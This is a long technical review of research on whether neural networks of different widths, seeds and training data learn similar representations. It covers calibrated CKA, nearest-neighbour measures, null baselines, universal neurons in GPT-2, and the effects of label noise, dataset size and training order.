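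Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis on 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For unbiased CKA, which already corrects for width, the correlation fell from 0.65 to −0.01, probably because calibration also corrects for choosing the best layers. For mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation hardly changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. Gröger and colleagues conclude that more capable models increasingly agree on which inputs are close to each other, but that there is little evidence of convergence in the overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

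In September 2026, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* argued that this comparison changes two things at once. Mutual nearest neighbours is local and considers only which inputs are related, whereas CKA is global and also depends on how strongly they are related. The paper introduces a global measure that considers only which inputs are related. It connects all the inputs in each network with the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counts the links that the two networks' trees share. After calibration, all 204 pairs of networks shared more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally rose with model capability. The measure also ranked the pairs in nearly the same order as mutual nearest neighbours did (rank correlation 0.968).

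The paper then gave a shared link less weight the more its relative length differed between the two networks. In a strict version, where a 1 per cent difference cut a link's weight to 37 per cent, only about 6 per cent of the original agreement remained for both neighbours and tree links. The weighting was bound to reduce agreement somewhat, but the rise in agreement with capability also flattened. The paper concludes that models converge on which inputs are related, at both scales, and much less on the distances between them.

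The point about distances seems stronger to me than the point about scale, because a minimum spanning tree is not very global. It always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half the tree. Some of the close agreement between the two measures therefore follows from how they are defined.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question whether even the neighbour result is local. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 inputs are the nearest 1 per cent, which may include any picture of roughly the right kind. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million images and captions and still counted ten neighbours, agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that at least part of this fall occurs because adding inputs brings the boundary of the neighbourhood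 closer. But two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the harder test can't be the whole explanation. The score of 0.008 is also far above the chance level, which is less than one in a million, even though it means the two models share very few neighbours.

The trend with capability is also disputed. Koepke and colleagues measure capability with reasoning tests and find that the trend levels off for recent language models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the trend depends on the captions. With detailed captions written by people, agreement correlated at 0.66 with scores on a general-knowledge test, both before and after calibration, compared with 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) reports that language models differ in how consistently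 they represent different captions of the same scene. Correcting CKA for this changes both the ranking of the models and the interpretation of trends with size.

### Why beating the shuffle is not enough

All 204 pairs scored above the shuffled baseline on both CKA and mutual nearest neighbours. This isn't surprising, because shuffling tests only whether two networks are unrelated, which is false for almost any two functions of the same inputs. Given two untrained networks, two nearly identical photographs will usually produce similar activations within each.

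A simple case shows how large this effect can be. Take two layers with independent random weights and no ReLU, and give them inputs that vary equally in p uncorrelated directions. With unlimited inputs, all chance correlations vanish and the shuffled baseline is 0. Yet CKA is still about

√( dx·dy / ((p + dx + 1)(p + dy + 1)) )

This formula is almost the same as the earlier one, but uses the number of input directions instead of the number of inputs. For p = 50, it gives scores of 0.66 for two layers of width 100, 0.79 for widths 100 and 1,000, and 0.95 for two layers of width 1,000. A wide random layer preserves the distances between its inputs almost perfectly, so two such layers have nearly the same geometry. Calibration by shuffling doesn't change these scores, and one could easily mistake them for evidence that wider networks learn more similar features.

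Gröger and colleagues found a calibrated CKA of zero when they fed the same random Gaussian inputs to pairs of unrelated random networks. The formula also gives values near zero if the inputs vary in far more directions than the layers have units. But neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, so most of the variation lies in relatively few directions, and two networks can be much more similar just because they receive the same photographs.

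Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, demonstrated this problem with image classifiers. They made two random networks by adding different random noise to all the weights of a trained one. On 20 images, the first layers of the two random networks had a CKA of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for the first layers of the trained network and a copy trained further on a similar dataset. They then estimated the part of each network's table of similarities between images that could be predicted from the similarities between the raw images, and subtracted it. The random pair's score fell to 0.43 and the trained pair's to 0.72, so the trained pair now scored higher, as one would expect.

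Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They gave 22,248 photographs of objects to 162 vision models and summarised the similarities between the photographs in each model with 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a weight of zero or more. For every pair of models, they matched the dimensions one-to-one, measured how well the matched dimensions agreed, and calibrated the result by shuffling the photographs. They repeated the procedure with random noise, raw pixels and untrained networks.

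| Comparison | Average calibrated agreement |
|---|---|
| Random noise with trained models | 0.030 |
| Raw pixels with trained models | 0.031 |
| Untrained networks with trained models | 0.047 |
| Trained models with each other | 0.196 |
| Untrained networks with each other | 0.223 |

Untrained networks agreed with each other slightly more than trained networks did (0.223 versus 0.196), so using the shuffled baseline as the only control would suggest that untrained networks share features at least as much as trained ones. These scores don't show that training contributes nothing, because untrained networks scored only 0.047 against trained ones, barely more than random noise. The dimensions that untrained networks share are largely different from those that trained networks share. Training seems to replace the shared structure that comes from the networks' inputs and design with other shared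 structure.

### What stronger nulls rule out

Each stronger null keeps one possible source of similarity but removes the kind of sharing the researcher wants to detect, so a score above the null can't be due to that source alone.

| Null | What it keeps | What it removes | What a higher score rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled inputs | each network's activations and width | the pairing of activations by input | no relation at all |
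| Untrained networks of the same widths | inputs, design, widths | everything learned | similarity from inputs and design alone |
| Randomly rotated units | the subspace and all distances between inputs | the original axes | a shared subspace with unrelated axes |
| Networks trained on shuffled labels | inputs, design, widths, training method | the link between inputs and correct labels | similarity that training produces whatever the labels |

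**Untrained networks** used as a baseline should have the same two widths as the trained pair. In the example with 50 input directions, untrained layers score 0.66 when both have width 100 but 0.79 when the widths are 100 and 1,000, so a baseline from two narrow networks would be too low for comparing a narrow network with a wide one. The untrained networks should also have independent random starts. The random networks of Cui and colleagues don't fully meet this requirement because they are derived from the weights of a trained network.

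A pair of trained networks can share learned features and still score no higher than this null. Cui and colleagues compared 50 classifiers trained on small images with one trained on a larger dataset, and tested whether each pair was more similar than pairs of random networks. With noise-altered networks as the null, CKA detected all the trained pairs in the first of eight blocks of layers, 94 per cent in the second, and none from the third onwards. After they subtracted the similarity of the raw images, it detected all of them in the first four blocks but still none in the last four. The trained networks may have little in common in the later blocks, or the random networks may score so high there that CKA can't distinguish trained pairs from random ones. Mahner and colleagues compared untrained with trained networks, which helps with this ambiguity because it tests whether the features that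 trained networks share were already there before training.

**Randomly rotated units.** Multiplying one network's activation table by a random rotation replaces its units with random mixtures of them. This null is useless for measures that rotations don't change, such as CKA. For unit matching, it distinguishes networks that share individual units from those that share only a subspace, and researchers use it to compare networks of the same width trained from different seeds.

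If a layer has 100 uncorrelated units of equal variance, each unit's best match in a rotated copy of the layer has an average correlation of about 0.25, which is not negligible. With 1,000 units, the average is about 0.10. In this case the rotation baseline falls as width rises, whereas the baseline from shuffled inputs rises. Rotation also removes the many exact zeros in ReLU activations. If a real pair of networks scores above the rotation baseline, part of the difference could arise because both networks' units are inactive on most inputs.

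**Shuffled labels.** Training makes some directions in a layer much larger than others, and this might make two networks look alike even if they learned different things. Untrained networks can't reveal effects like this, which training has regardless of the task. To test for them, researchers can assign the training labels to the images at random and train networks of the same widths until they memorise the labels.

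If both networks are trained on the same random labels, their last hidden layers will share at least the directions that encode those labels, as in XOR networks A and B. A pair trained on real labels that is more similar than this null shares more than common targets and memorisation would explain. If each network gets its own random labels, the null includes only the similarity that comes from fitting labels in general, so it is easier to exceed.

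A wide network may be able to memorise random labels that a narrow one can't, because the narrow one has too few parameters for the number of training examples. The narrow null network, trained on random labels, would then differ from the real one both in its labels and in how well it fits them. Training all the networks, real and null, on fewer images would make the comparison fairer.

Two units could exceed all four baselines and still represent different features, like the correlated fur and dog-body units in Olah and colleagues' example. Telling those features apart requires inputs that have one without the other, such as pictures of cats or shaved dogs.

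## Do networks of the same width learn the same features from different random starts?

Suppose a narrow network and a wide one share 40 per cent of their units. Width may not explain the difference, because two narrow networks trained from different seeds might also share only 40 per cent. A comparison across widths therefore needs both a null baseline and a seed ceiling, which is the score that two networks of the same width reach when they differ only in seed.

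Scores can exceed the ceiling. Under best-partner matching, a narrow network can score higher against a wide network than against another narrow one, because the wide network has more candidate partners. The ceiling can also differ between widths.

### Shared units and shared groups in image classifiers

Li and colleagues trained four image classifiers from different random starts, each beginning with five convolutional layers. Each unit in these layers is a small filter that scans the image and gives one activation at each position. For each unit in one network, Li and colleagues looked for the unit in the same layer of another network whose activations were most correlated with its own.

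| Layer | Units | Units with no partner above a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

Even in the first layer, the correlations ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. Most units with high correlations had the same partner under both one-to-one and best-partner matching. Where the partners differed, the one-to-one partner often had a much lower correlation, as one would expect if the networks use different numbers of units for the same thing. Li and colleagues found such cases when they grouped the units of both networks by their correlations. One group contained four units from the first network and three from the second, all responding to green objects.

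They also predicted each unit of one network from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that pushes the weights towards zero. In the first layer, the predictions used an average of 4.7 units and had an error of 0.235, compared with 0.170 without the penalty. In the second layer, they used an average of 2.5 units and had an error of 0.392, compared with 0.372 without the penalty. The heaviest penalty gave errors of about 0.5 in every layer. Compared with that, the first-layer predictions were fairly good and the second-layer predictions were much less so.

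In the third to fifth layers, the errors were between 0.43 and 0.48 even without a penalty. This is weak evidence that the networks differ there, because a mild penalty reduced the error (from 0.434 to 0.383 in the third layer), so the fitting procedure was evidently part of the problem. Li and colleagues concluded that networks share some units and some small subspaces that they represent with different units, and that other units have no counterpart. They did not compare their scores with a null baseline, so some of the agreement in the first layer may come from small filters scanning the same pixels.

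Recent theory helps explain why the number of units per feature varies. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studies networks that learn to combine two elements of a mathematical group, such as adding hours on a clock. Each unit starts with a mixture of periodic patterns, which compete during training until one dominates, and the random start determines which one. In *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026), a ReLU student network learns to match a teacher. The student's units first turn towards the teacher's directions and then grow. The random start determines each unit's share of the result, and the predicted and final shares correlate at 0.948 or more on a logarithmic scale. In both cases, a second seed can divide the same features differently among the units.

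### A stricter test for shared subspaces

In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) developed a more formal test for shared subspaces. A group of units in one network matches a group in the other if weighted sums of each group's units can reproduce every unit in the other group to within ε times the length of that unit's activation column. To find the largest match, the algorithm starts with all the units in both layers and keeps deleting any unit that the other network's remaining units can't reproduce, until there are none left to delete. The score is the share of units that remain.

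Wang and colleagues applied the test to VGG and ResNet image classifiers, with five seeds for each experiment. Most convolutional layers scored very low, and in deep networks the score was almost zero. Layers near the input or output sometimes scored higher, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the networks sharing the same input images and output labels. Even in these layers, they found few matches between small groups of neurons, so the similarity appeared only when whole layers were compared.

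This is weaker evidence against shared subspaces than it looks, because the criterion either keeps a unit or deletes it, with no partial credit. Suppose that 90 per cent of every unit's squared length lies in a subspace shared by both networks, and the other 10 per cent is private to each network. Each unit can then be reproduced with an error of √0.1, or 0.32 times its length, at best. The procedure deletes every unit at ε = 0.30, giving a score of 0, and keeps them all at ε = 0.32, giving a score of 1. If the variance of the shared and private parts is spread evenly over the same number of directions in each, CKA is 0.81/0.82, or 0.99. In less uniform layers, each deletion also leaves fewer units to reproduce the rest, so a few poor matches can cause many more deletions.

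Wang and colleagues ask whether the networks learn different representations or whether subspace matching is a poor measure. CKA was later found to almost always identify the corresponding layer in an image classifier trained from a different random start, which suggests that subspace matching was at least partly responsible for the apparent differences.

### Do the units' own axes matter?

In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) tested whether the choice of axes within a subspace is arbitrary, which might explain why two networks can share a subspace but not their units. In an image classifier with 92 per cent accuracy, they applied a random rotation to a layer's sums just before the ReLU, froze the layer and retrained all the layers after it. If all axes worked equally well, retraining should have restored the accuracy. Instead,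 the error rose about as much as when they gave the frozen layers random weights, so the network's accuracy depends heavily on the axes on which the ReLU acts.

However, different networks don't learn the same axes. Brown and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet20 classifiers with independent random starts and data orders, matched their units one-to-one, and averaged the match score over all layers. The score stayed far below 1 and hardly changed as they made the networks up to 32 times wider. Except among the narrowest networks, untrained pairs even scored higher than trained pairs.

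Brown and colleagues take this as evidence against convergence at the level of units. It is good evidence that the match is far from complete, but trained networks could still share some units. Training may replace the resemblance between untrained networks with a different kind, as in Mahner and colleagues' comparison of vision models. A comparison with randomly rotated units would have tested more directly whether the axes are special. The result may also depend on the task. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that special axes arise from the constraints of a task, and predicts strong alignment for minimal solutions to hard tasks. A classifier 32 times the usual width that sorts small images into ten classes is far from a minimal solution to a hard task.

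One can average the weights of two wide networks with little loss of accuracy after reordering their units to match, which led some researchers to expect wide networks to learn the same features. But Brown and colleagues found that this loss of accuracy also shrinks with width when the units aren't reordered, and even when a trained network is averaged with a random one. Wide networks seem to tolerate averaging largely because they are more robust to noise than narrow ones.

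Brown and colleagues made the axes of two networks agree more closely by copying the first blocks of layers from one network into another, freezing them and training the remaining layers from a new random start. Freezing two blocks was enough to raise the matching score considerably, both in a convolutional network and in a Transformer for images. This suggests that the axes of later layers depend partly on those of earlier ones. But some of the increase may be automatic, because the scores are averaged over all layers, including the frozen ones, which match perfectly by construction.

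### Universal neurons in GPT-2

In the largest of these studies of individual units, Gurnee and colleagues did use randomly rotated units as a baseline. They studied two early language models, GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, comparing five copies of each that differed only in their random seed. The units were in the models' MLP layers, which process each token (a word or part of a word) separately.

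For every unit in the first model, they computed its correlation with every unit in each of the other four over 100 million tokens of text. Storing the activations of just two models would have taken 36 petabytes, so they kept running totals and calculated the correlations at the end. They then repeated the comparison after multiplying each layer's activations by a random matrix that approximates a rotation. The excess correlation of unit i is

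ϱᵢ = (1/4) Σₘ (maxⱼ rᵢⱼ − maxⱼ r̃ᵢⱼ)

where the sum runs over the other four models, r is a correlation with an original unit and r̃ a correlation with a rotated one. If a unit's best partner in every other model has a correlation of 0.8 and the best rotated unit reaches 0.2, its excess correlation is 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues call a unit universal if the value is above 0.5.

| Model | MLP units | Universal share | Approximate number |
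|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 98,304 | 1.23% | 1,250 |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 1.26% | 460 |
| GPT-2 small | 36,864 | 4.16% | 1,530 |

(For GPT-2 medium, the paper also gives a count of 1,253 units, which is 1.27 per cent.)

GPT-2 small has more universal units than GPT-2 medium, even in absolute terms. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that universal units may become rarer as models grow. *From Plato to Aristotle* objects that the subtracted baseline could grow with model size, which would lower the share even if the units matched equally well, and recommends using the same baseline for all sizes. Neither explanation accounts for Pythia-160M. It has as many layers and units as GPT-2 small, but its correlations and baseline are distributed almost exactly like those of GPT-2 medium. Pythia also differs from the GPT-2 models in its training text and some design details, so three models are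 too few to isolate the effect of size.

Whether a unit has a partner depends more on the unit than on the model we compare it with. On average, a unit's best correlation was only 0.049 higher in the most similar of the other four models than in the least similar. For universal units, the difference was 0.105. A unit's best partner also tended to be at a similar depth to the unit itself.

Universal units typically have large weights and are inactive on most tokens but very active on a few, as one would expect of a unit that detects a single feature. The activations of other units, before the layer applies its fixed function, usually follow a bell curve roughly. Most of the universal units that Gurnee and colleagues examined had a clear interpretation. Many respond to a particular word, and for 18 of the 26 letters, some units respond to the letter and to tokens that begin with it. Others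 respond to a comma in the previous token, to the position in the text, to negation or to a topic.

*Complete or Sparse* (2026) reports a similar link between interpretability and matching in models of different designs. The paper scores each unit in four image networks by how selective and interpretable its responses are. In all twelve directed comparisons, units with higher scores tended to have better matches in the other network. The relationship was weaker among three language models.

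### Emergence, persistence and ablation

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, examined when universal units appear during training. They used five GPT-2 small models at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps (25, 50 and 75 per cent of the way through) and tried three thresholds for excess correlation.

| Training steps | Universal share, threshold 0.4 | Universal share, threshold 0.5 | Universal share, threshold 0.6 |
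|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

At every threshold, more than four-fifths of the final share was already present at the first checkpoint, so most of the matching arises in the first quarter of training. Individual units are also fairly stable. Over 80 per cent of universal units were still universal at the next checkpoint, with a rate above 90 per cent in the last two layers and a lower one in the early middle layers. Some of the losses may be trivial, because a unit just above the threshold needs only a small change to drop below it.

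The 5.71 per cent can't be compared directly with Gurnee and colleagues' 4.16 per cent. Nandan and colleagues calculated the share of universal units for each partner model separately and then averaged the shares, whereas Gurnee and colleagues averaged each unit's excess correlations first. A unit with excess correlations of 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 is universal for two of the four partners under Nandan and colleagues' method, but not under Gurnee and colleagues', because its average of 0.45 is below the threshold. Nandan and colleagues also used only 5 million tokens. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), which matches units across models of different sizes and families, found that the set of matched units became more stable as the amount of text increased from a thousand to 100 million tokens.

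Nandan and colleagues then ablated universal units by setting their outputs to zero. This substantially changed the models' predictions and increased their errors, while ablating non-universal units had little effect. They conclude that universal units are core components of what the models have learned.

This experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The paper describes the comparison group both as "control" units and as all the non-universal units, without giving its size. If the group included every non-universal unit, the models would work almost normally without about 94 per cent of their MLP units, which is hard to believe. A smaller control group is more plausible, but it would need to match the universal units in number, layer and size of weights. Universal units have large weights, so removing them should have a larger effect whether or not other models share them. The layer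 also matters, because ablating universal units in the first layer did far more damage than ablating them in any other layer. Many universal units in the first two layers identify the current word, and later layers probably depend on that information.

### How few units can match while representations agree

These results depend heavily on the threshold. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no principled threshold", and in the follow-up the share at 0.4 was almost five times the share at 0.6. At all three thresholds, most neurons have no close partner, but a figure such as "4 per cent of neurons are universal" means little without the threshold.

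A threshold of 0.5 is also hard to meet for units that mix features. The correlation of 0.58 between a single-feature unit and one that mixes three features counts only if the best rotated unit's correlation is below 0.08, even though both networks represent the feature. The universal share therefore depends partly on how many units carry a single feature, not just on how many features the networks share.

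Two representations can agree perfectly even if few of their units match. For example, two layers might each have 3,072 units, like those in GPT-2 small, with all units uncorrelated and of equal variance. If 4 per cent of the units are identical in both layers and the other 96 per cent in one layer are a random rotation of those in the other, only the identical 4 per cent will count as universal, because the best partners of the rest have correlations of less than 0.1. CKA is still exactly 1, because it ignores rotations.

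Trained networks show a weaker form of this pattern. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) used several methods to align the representations of two networks from different seeds. They then measured the average distance remaining between the networks' activations for the same input, as a fraction of the representation's diameter.

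| Pair of networks | Reordering the units | Rotation | Any linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Pythia-160M models | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Two ResNet-18 classifiers | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

Some improvement was inevitable because reordering is a special case of rotation, but rotation removed almost a third of the error left after reordering for Pythia and nearly half for ResNet-18. Allowing any linear map reduced the error relatively little beyond that. The two networks in each pair have similar geometry but largely different axes.

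Nelson and colleagues also tested whether the networks share directions that aren't individual units. They used independent component analysis, which looks within a single network for directions whose values are as statistically independent of each other as possible. After they had applied it to each network separately, reordering the resulting directions closed 25 per cent of the gap between reordering and rotation for Pythia, and 40 per cent for ResNet-18. The method never compares the two networks when it chooses the directions, so this agreement suggests that they share some directions as well as a subspace. (Sparse autoencoders, a more common way to find such directions, depend on a random seed of their own.)

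A similar contrast exists between a language model's attention heads and its residual stream, the running total to which all heads and MLP layers add their outputs. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-style models in 26 configurations, most with 50 seeds each. For each head, they found the head in the same layer of another model that distributes its attention over the text most similarly. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was close to 1 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. The residual streams, compared with CKA, scored consistently higher. It is plausible that they are more alike, because different contributions can add up to similar totals, but the two scores aren't on the same scale. Attention weights are never negative, so even two unrelated heads have a positive similarity, and CKA has its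 own chance level.

Bali and colleagues also found that the agreement between heads depends on how the models are trained. When they replaced the optimiser Adam with AdamW, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, heads in the deeper models became clearly more similar across seeds, with almost no change in how well the models predicted text. The similarity of the residual streams hardly changed. A seed ceiling for individual components therefore applies only to networks trained in the same way, even if networks trained differently perform equally well.

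## What changes when the training data differ?

Networks that differ only in their seed have usually seen the same examples, but in practice networks often differ in their data too. They might learn from separate samples of the same source, from small or noisy samples, or from different sources, or they might see examples in a different order. Each of these can change what two networks share, so one can't attribute a difference between a narrow and a wide network to width if their training data also differed.

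### Separate samples from one noisy source

Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, study a case simple enough to solve exactly. A teacher multiplies each of d input numbers by a fixed weight, sums the products and adds random noise. Two students each train on their own n examples from this teacher. The students are two-layer networks without ReLUs. If their weights start small, training makes the hidden layer respond to a single direction in the input. The correlation ρ between the directions that the two students learn depends on two quantities. SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the variance of the teacher's weights divided by the variance of the noise, and α = n/d is the number of samples per input dimension. For large n and d,

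ρ = SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1)) if α > 1

ρ = α·SNR / (SNR + 1/(1 − α)) if α < 1

With more samples than dimensions, each student learns the teacher's weights plus an error from the noise in its own examples. The two students' errors are independent, so ρ is the teacher's share of the variance in the learned weights. With fewer samples than dimensions, a student can learn only the part of the teacher that lies in the directions its samples span, which are a fraction α of all directions. Two separate datasets mostly span different directions, which explains the extra factor α.

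| Samples per dimension (α) | ρ, SNR = 1 | ρ, SNR = 5 | ρ, no noise | Test error, SNR = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 2.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | infinite |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1 | 1.25 |

(The test error is the mean squared error when the teacher's weights and the noise both have variance 1. A student that always answered 0 would score 2.)

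Small samples and noise reduce agreement in different ways. Without noise, ρ equals α until the students have as many samples as dimensions, and from then on they recover the teacher exactly. With any noise, doubling the data from half a sample per dimension to one reduces ρ to 0. At that point, a student has just enough freedom to fit every noisy answer exactly, but only by using very large weights in some directions.

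Better generalisation doesn't always come with more alignment. Students have almost the same test error at 0.1 and 2 samples per dimension, but ρ is ten times as high at 2. From 0.1 to 0.5, the error gets worse while ρ more than triples. Umar and Laio make the same point by varying the SNR. With very few samples, students with a higher SNR agree more but have a larger test error. This evidence is less convincing because the test error depends on the scale of the answers. If the noise stays fixed and the teacher's weights grow, failing to learn the same share of the teacher produces a larger error. At α = 0.1, raising the SNR from 1 to 5 increases the error from 2.01 to 5.61, but as a fraction of the variance of the answers, the error falls from 1.01 to 0.94.

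The number of hidden units does not appear in the formula. A trained student's hidden layer varies along one direction however many units it has, so a narrow and a wide student should agree as closely as two students of equal width. The proof assumes that both datasets have the same principal directions, which separate random samples don't. This assumption seems harmless, because the argument above doesn't need it and simulations with 200 input dimensions and 100 hidden units matched the formula. The restriction to linear networks with small initial weights matters more.

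Umar and Laio therefore repeated the experiment with ReLU students of 20 hidden units. Alignment again rose with the SNR and dipped at an intermediate sample size, though not to zero. The dip was now near 4,000 samples, the number of weights between the 200 inputs and the 20 hidden units, whereas the linear students' dip was at 200. If the dip follows the number of weights at other widths too, width does matter for ReLU networks. With 4,000 examples, a 20-unit student would be at the dip, but a 200-unit student would have ten times as many weights as examples. (Dataset size also affects the "block structure" of very large networks, in which many successive layers have nearly the same representation.)

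They found the same pattern in image classifiers trained on separate sets of 100 to 25,000 photographs. Replacing more labels with random ones lowered the alignment score, which measures how well close neighbours in one network predict distances in the other. The score was lowest near the size at which the networks could just fit their training set. Both networks in a pair started from the same weights, which isolates the effect of the data, but networks with different seeds might agree less. The score is also insensitive to weak agreement. In the linear case, it is only 0.02 for a correlation of 0.5 and 0.19 for 0.8.

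### The same noisy labels

Noise has a different effect if both networks receive the same wrong labels. In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) trained ten networks at each of many widths on the same data from different random starts. They measured how well an input's nearest neighbour in one network predicted its neighbours in another. As width increased, agreement between hidden layers fell around the point where the networks began to overfit, then rose again. In the widest networks, it was almost perfect at every noise level. The output layers did not converge in this way when the labels were noisy.

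Umar and colleagues also found that, in very wide networks, an input's neighbours in a hidden layer trained on correct labels predicted its neighbours in a layer with random weights, and vice versa. Much of the agreement between wide networks despite the noise may therefore come from distances that a wide layer preserves before any training, rather than from learning the same features. The noise may mainly affect the output layer. Training on entirely random labels did change the hidden layers, and made them less informative than layers with random weights.

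### Shared examples and shared tasks

In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) varied how many training examples two networks of the same design shared, from none to all, while keeping the size of each dataset fixed. CKA generally rose with the overlap in both image classifiers and small language models. The trend also appeared on test images from other collections, so it was not limited to inputs resembling the training data.

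To separate the effect of the task from that of the examples, they made 800,000 images, each with a coloured shape and a digit. The two networks in each pair received the same images, but the overlap between their tasks varied. At the lowest overlap, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit. At intermediate levels, each named two of the three properties (shape, digit and colour), with one in common, and at the highest level both named all three. CKA rose with the overlap, but so did the number of classes, from 8 and 10 at the lowest level to 800 for both networks at the highest. Learning finer distinctions might make two networks more alike even without more overlap between their tasks. Training both networks to name only the shape would help to separate the two explanations, because their tasks would overlap fully with only 8 classes.

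Networks trained on different datasets can also learn similar representations. Simon and colleagues cite this result for networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of object photographs, and Places, a collection of scenes. The evidence comes from stitching the early layers of one network to the later layers of another.

### Training history

In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) tested whether networks that first train on different data become alike when they later train on the same data. Each pair of small convolutional networks started with identical weights and trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One network trained on the digits 0 to 4 and then on 5 to 9, and the other trained on the two groups in the reverse order. Both then received the same batches of all ten digits in the same order.

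In 16 of 20 pairs, the networks reached at least 97 per cent accuracy and came within 0.2 percentage points of each other during the first 10,000 shared training steps. At that point, their CKA, averaged over two hidden layers, was only 0.86, and they disagreed on about 3 per cent of the test images. For five pairs, Mutlu continued the shared training to 50,000 steps, or about 128 passes through the data, and the average CKA fell slightly, from 0.85 at 10,000 steps to 0.81. The networks differed by a similar amount when both saw all ten digits throughout but received upright and rotated images in opposite orders, so the effect doesn't depend on learning separate sets of labels.

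The networks still contained almost the same information about the digits. Mutlu trained new linear classifiers on the frozen activations of both networks. With 500 examples per digit, the classifiers' accuracy differed between the two networks by an average of only 0.09 percentage points. With 50 examples per digit, the gap was 0.58 points, so the arrangement of the information affected how easily a classifier could learn from a small sample.

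Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, list several ways in which training history can persist, such as the running averages kept by the optimiser or by normalisation layers. Mutlu's design rules out both, because it resets the optimiser before the shared phase and has no normalisation layers. Any difference that remains must be in the weights. The order of the digits may not have caused that difference, because the study has no control pairs that share starting weights and task order but have their examples shuffled differently within each task. If such pairs also had a CKA of 0.86, the result would be evidence of how easily training diverges rather than of a lasting effect of task order. The lack of any decline over 50,000 steps fits this alternative at least as well as it fits a fading memory. The experiments also don't show how large the effect would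 be in a modern network, since they all used one small design on handwritten digits.

Theory suggests that earlier training does not always leave a trace in a network. In *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, Ger and Barak (2026) analysed simple recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves at each time step. A few summary quantities determine such a network's output. Others don't affect the output but influence what the network learns next, and some of these set the lengths and angles of its hidden activity. Ger and Barak trained a linear network on task A, then on task B, then on A again. With ordinary gradient descent, both kinds of quantity returned exactly to their earlier values. This happened because training keeps a certain combination of the weights constant, so if the quantities that affect the output return, the others must too. When noise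 was added to the labels, this combination no longer stayed constant, and the quantities that don't affect the output drifted while the output stayed nearly the same. In nonlinear networks, traces of earlier tasks arise more readily. Mutlu's ReLU networks are nonlinear, and replacing the ReLU with a version that lets through a small negative signal raised the final CKA from 0.85 to 0.89, though in only five pairs.

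Language models may represent the order of their training data as a feature. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that activations linearly encode how recently in training a model learned something. Two models trained on the same texts in different orders could therefore represent the same information but differ along the direction that encodes recency.

### Features of single training examples

With little data, a network may not learn features that apply beyond its training set. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) examined this in a toy network that compresses 10,000 features into two hidden units and tries to reconstruct them. Each feature is absent from 99.9 per cent of examples, so a typical example contains about ten. When the training set was small, the network stored examples instead of features. The hidden activations of the training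 examples formed the corners of a regular polygon, while the directions of the individual features looked disordered. With large training sets, the network represented five features as the corners of a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995. Test error peaked at intermediate training set sizes.

In a comment published with the study, Adam Jermyn replicated the three stages and investigated what determines the transition to general features. Changing how strongly training penalises large weights did not move the transition. It depended on how often each feature appeared, and occurred once each feature had appeared about ten times in the training data. This makes sense because a feature that appears only once always appears with the same other features, so the network has no basis for separating it from them. At the original frequency of one in a thousand, ten appearances require about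 10,000 examples. The transition occurred at about 5,000 examples in the original study and 20,000 in the replication, a difference nobody explained.

Two networks trained on separate small datasets can't share features that represent individual training examples, because neither network was trained on the other's examples. Even with the same small dataset, the examples could be arranged around the polygon in a different order for each seed. Large datasets don't guarantee shared features in this toy network either. All 10,000 features are equally common and equally important, so if two networks each learned five at random, they would have an average of 0.0025 features in common. For two networks to learn the same features, the data must make some features more useful or more frequent than others.

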